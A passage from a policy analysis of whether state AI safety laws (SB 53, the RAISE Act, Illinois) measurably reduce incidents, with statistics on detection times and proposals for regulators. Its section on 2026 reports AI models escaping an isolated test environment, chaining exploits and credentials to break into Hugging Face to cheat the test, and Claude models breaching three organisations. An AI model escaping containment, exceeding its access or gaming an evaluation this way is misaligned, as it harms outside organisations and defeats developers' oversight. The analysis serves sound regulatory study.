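It is also unclear how many incidents developers will report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the law supports its point. Illinois will have independent audits, but these check compliance with the section on risk plans and transparency, not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor will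 probably examine how a developer identifies incidents, since its plan must cover that, but the act does not clearly require anyone to check that the developer reported every incident to the state.

Reports from employee whistleblowers may provide a partial check. California's attorney general must publish a separate yearly summary of them, also from January 2027. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including a theft of model weights that damages only property, so the summary could include events that don't belong in the main count.

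### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes the OpenAI case. Several models were taking an internal test of their hacking ability in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. They found an unknown flaw in a server and used it to get online. They then combined further flaws and login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it.

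Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests that went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | No, according to the state |
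| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July from Anthropic | Probably not, on the same reading |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's answer on Hugging Face. The first three categories clearly did not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth is more arguable, because the models got around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. But officials would also have had to find that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

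A different definition could have changed the answer. An early version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate website, counted events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the first kind it listed was a frontier model acting autonomously. The Hugging Face attack would have had a good chance of qualifying under that version. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

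OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. If legislators also made such conduct reportable, the official count of incidents could rise in the first year under the new definition even if models behaved no differently.

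### Did incidents rise because of the law?

Suppose an evaluator finds no break-ins of this kind in 2025 and counts these four in 2026. A critic who cited the rise after SB 53 took effect would have only weak evidence that the rate had changed at all, even before considering other causes. If the rate had been constant, the chance that all four would fall in 2026 is (1/2)^4, or about 6%. If the evaluator counts the two disclosures instead of the four victims, the chance is 25%.

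If the rate did rise, more capable models are a likely reason. Breaking into Hugging Face required models to find an unknown flaw and combine it with others. Developers might have run equally careless tests in 2025 without anything escaping, because their models were less capable. The newer models would have arrived in 2026 even without the law.

The number of people chatting with an AI model is a poor measure of exposure because these break-ins happened during tests. An evaluator would need the number of test runs in which a model could write and execute code, which developers don't have to publish.

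Counts also depend on when incidents are disclosed. A count made on 30 June 2026 would have shown no break-ins, although at least one had already happened. Some events from 2025 may still be unknown. SB 53's reporting duty probably does not explain the rise, though, because the state did not consider the best-known incident reportable.

The break-ins are better evidence about the law's coverage than about its effect. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight. That requirement did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. It may have prevented other attacks, or it may not have changed what developers did.

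### A quiet 2027 would prove little

Suppose that no such break-ins happen in 2027. Supporters could then say that incidents fell from four to zero as New York and Illinois joined California. If the rate and the amount of testing stayed the same, the chance that all four would fall in 2026 is again about 6%. If developers ran only half as much risky testing in 2027, two thirds of the exposure would be in 2026, and the chance would be

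(2/3)^4 = 20%.

A reduction in risky testing is plausible. Diario TI reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier model work after the attack and tightened the rules for its research environments. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had also strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training. These steps came within about a month of the disclosure but more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, so the attack is a more likely cause than the law. Incidents may also fall simply because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one.

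The laws might still deserve some credit. After a scandal, a company may tighten its controls partly because it expects stricter rules. Incident counts alone can't separate a company's response to its own failure from its response to legislators, but internal records of when and why managers approved each change would help an evaluator do so.

A drop would be more informative if it began when a specific legal duty took effect rather than with the response to the attack. In Illinois, the reporting duty begins in 2027 and audits begin in 2028, so the state could have a year of reports from before the audits. California and New York will already require risk plans by then, so audits will be the main new duty for large developers. The comparison would require Illinois to publish separate figures for 2027 and 2028 in its first report. Some developers may prepare for their audits early, which would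 make the audits' effect look smaller.

### How long would detection take?

The waiting time depends on how many comparable incidents would happen without the laws. Incidents are comparable if they meet the same definition throughout, involve the same kind of system and have the same chance of being recorded.

As calculated earlier, detecting a halving with 80% power takes about 23 expected incidents with a known baseline, 46 per period with an equally long measured one, and 184 per period with a trend. Dividing these numbers by the yearly rate gives the number of years needed after the law:

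| Incidents a year without the law | Known, stable baseline | Equally long measured baseline | Equally long baseline with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 37 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9 |

For SB 53, the first column would end in mid-2030, April 2028 or February 2027. Researchers who depend on California's yearly reports would have to wait until the following January, in 2031, 2029 or 2028.

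Halving the number of incidents would also be a large effect for laws that rely mainly on transparency. To detect a 25% fall with a known baseline, an evaluator needs about 109 expected incidents, which would take about eleven years at ten incidents a year.

These rates are hypothetical. SB 53's definition may produce far fewer than five reports a year. At one a year, detecting a halving of the rate would take 23 years even with a known baseline. If California's first report lists no incidents, the rule of three would put the upper limit at three reported incidents a year, so the report would barely narrow the range of possible waiting times.

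Measuring the baseline is also a practical problem, because capable AI agents are so new that the relevant period before the laws may be only a year or two. If comparable incidents happened 20 times a year, a one-year baseline would be too short, no matter how much data were collected after the law. With a two-year baseline, the evaluator would need about 2.7 years of data after the law, and with a three-year baseline, just under two years.

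Growth in the incident rate would shorten the wait but make the baseline less certain. Suppose incidents occur at a rate of five a year when a law starts, and the evaluator believes the rate would double every year without it. The 23 expected incidents would then accumulate in about two years, instead of the 4.6 years needed at a constant rate. But if the rate would have grown by only 50% a year without the law, about 16 incidents would occur in those two years even if the law had no effect. The evaluator would report a fall of about 30%, due entirely to assuming the wrong growth rate.

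### When several incidents share a cause

The waiting times also depend on the assumption that incidents are independent. Anthropic's three break-ins may not have been independent. Its tests were misconfigured, and if one testing contractor set them all up, a single mistake could explain all three break-ins. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in OpenAI's attack, but it would not be sensible to count this as 700 independent incidents.

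If mistakes happen independently, the variance of the yearly total divided by its mean is

(sum of the squared cluster sizes)/(total number of incidents).

With ten separate incidents the ratio is 10/10 = 1, as in the Poisson model. If three of the ten share a contractor's mistake and the other seven are separate, it is

(3² + 7 × 1²)/10 = 1.6.

The number of incidents an evaluator needs rises by about the same factor:

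| How ten incidents a year arise | Variance divided by mean | Years to detect a halving, known baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate incidents | 1 | 2.3 |
| One cluster of three, seven separate | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Two clusters of three, four separate | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Two clusters of five | 5 | 11 |

One solution is to count each mistake once. In the second row, there are eight independent mistakes a year, and detecting a halving of those would take about 2.9 years instead of 3.7. But this count only measures whether a law reduces the number of mistakes. It would miss the benefit of a law that made developers stop a faulty test after the first break-in, which would reduce the harm from each mistake. An evaluator should therefore report both counts and decide in advance which one is the main result.

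A shared contractor also weakens comparisons between companies. Its mistakes can cause incidents at all the developers it serves in the same month. When it fixes its systems, incidents can fall at all of them at once, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the contractor could mistake this for the effect of a law.

### What regulators could do now

Regulators could begin by agreeing on a core definition and keeping it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Updates may be necessary as the technology changes, but each one can alter the number of incidents counted. When a definition changes, officials could classify every new incident under both the old and new definitions for at least two years, so that researchers could see how much of any change in the count came from the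 new definition.

The three states could also give each incident a shared identifier and record when it happened, which mistake caused it, and whether it involved testing, internal use or a public product. The current laws require reports to include the date, an explanation of why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Even if officials keep individual records confidential, they could publish quarterly totals by date of occurrence, with duplicates removed.

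Exposure is the most serious gap, because none of the three state laws expressly requires developers to report it. Illinois and New York may be able to collect it anyway. Under both states' statutes, large developers must file disclosure statements containing all the information the state office requires. Developers renew these statements every year in Illinois and, under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), every two years in New York. Officials could ask for hours of agent use, the number of test runs with access to computer tools, and the number of environments connected to the internet. Developers might dispute whether the statutes let officials require these data, so clearer rules would help.

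Preserving records from before the laws is most urgent, because companies may delete old logs. Regulators could ask developers to keep their records from 2024 and 2025 and search them for events that would meet today's definitions. The same team should search the later logs with the same methods, since searching one period more thoroughly would make the number of events falsely appear to change. Developers have reason to fear lawsuits over what they find, so legislators might have to offer them some protection.

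A drill could help estimate how many incidents developers miss. An independent tester would plant harmless traces of incidents in a company's logs and record how many its staff noticed. If the staff found 30 of 50, the detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%. Repeating the drill each year would show whether a rise in reported incidents came partly from better detection. The drill would not measure whether the company then told the state about the incidents it detected.

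Regulators could also publish an analysis plan before they know the results. For SB 53, this plan might name one main outcome, such as unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems, count each independent mistake once, and start the post-period on 1 January 2026. It would state how the evaluator will estimate the baseline and which alternatives they will report beside the main result. The evaluator could run the main test when 23 incidents would have been expected without the law, instead of on a fixed date. Interim reports could give counts and intervals without declaring success or failure.

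Regulators could randomize the timing of audits. Illinois can't leave some large developers unaudited, because its act requires each of them to hire an auditor every year. California has no regular checks, so it could introduce them gradually. With six developers and four quarters, the state could randomly draw 12 of the 24 combinations of company and quarter for a close check of incident logs. There are about 2.7 million ways to make that draw, compared with 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. This design would work well for testing whether checks uncover unreported incidents, but less well for measuring harm, because a company checked in one quarter may behave differently in the next.

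States could also stagger the start of new duties. If California adopts OpenAI's proposal for monitoring models in training, it could randomly divide developers' test environments into two groups and require monitoring in one group six months earlier. There may be hundreds of environments, though there are only a few developers. Both groups would need the same method for detecting break-ins, or the monitored group would seem more dangerous simply because more of its break-ins were detected. Delaying a protection known to be effective would be hard to justify, so this design suits a measure whose benefit is uncertain or one that developers can't introduce everywhere at once.

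### Should legislators wait for the evidence?

Because a reliable result could take years, people disagree about what legislators should do in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They support measures such as more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and protection for outside researchers.

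Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against setting the standard of evidence too high. Industries such as tobacco used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the information about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may need evidence that only those companies can supply. Casper and colleagues therefore think regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study.

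The two papers largely agree on reporting and transparency. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as following the same approach. The argument for waiting for more evidence is weak here, because that evidence may never appear without a reporting duty.

The "evidence dilemma" that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe is most serious for duties that restrict what developers can do, because a mistaken restriction does more harm and may be difficult to remove. Their report recommends letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that the state does not yet do this. Several of the report's writers and advisers now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office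 of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but some of their employers have a direct interest in how the state applies the law.

Others think that California has already been too cautious about regulating AI. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, believes Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The 2026 break-ins support the claim that the reporting definition was too narrow, but they don't show that the broader bill would have prevented them.

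The waiting times strengthen the case against requiring proof of a law's effect before passing it. Nobody can observe how a law affects incidents until some government adopts it, and when the same few companies operate everywhere, a government learns from other governments' laws at about the same time as it would from its own. Legislators can reasonably ask for evidence that a danger exists and that a proposed duty addresses its cause, but if they also require evidence of a significant fall in incidents, they can never pass the first law.

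The harm from waiting can also be estimated. Suppose ten incidents a year would happen without a rule, and legislators think there is an even chance that the rule would halve them and an even chance that it would do nothing. They would expect it to prevent 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 incidents a year, so a delay of 2.3 years would allow about six more incidents on average. Whether that justifies the rule depends on how serious the incidents are and what burdens the rule would impose, including delays to useful products, and a significance test measures neither.

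Still, those who prefer to wait have a point that legislators who add a new duty every few months may never find out which ones help, and ineffective duties will remain because nobody can show that they failed. A review date in the law would reduce this risk if it allowed enough time. With ten expected incidents a year and a known baseline, a test after one year would detect a halving of the incident rate only 44% of the time. Three years would usually be enough to detect a halving but not a 25% fall, so the review would also have to consider near misses, audits and tests of the models.
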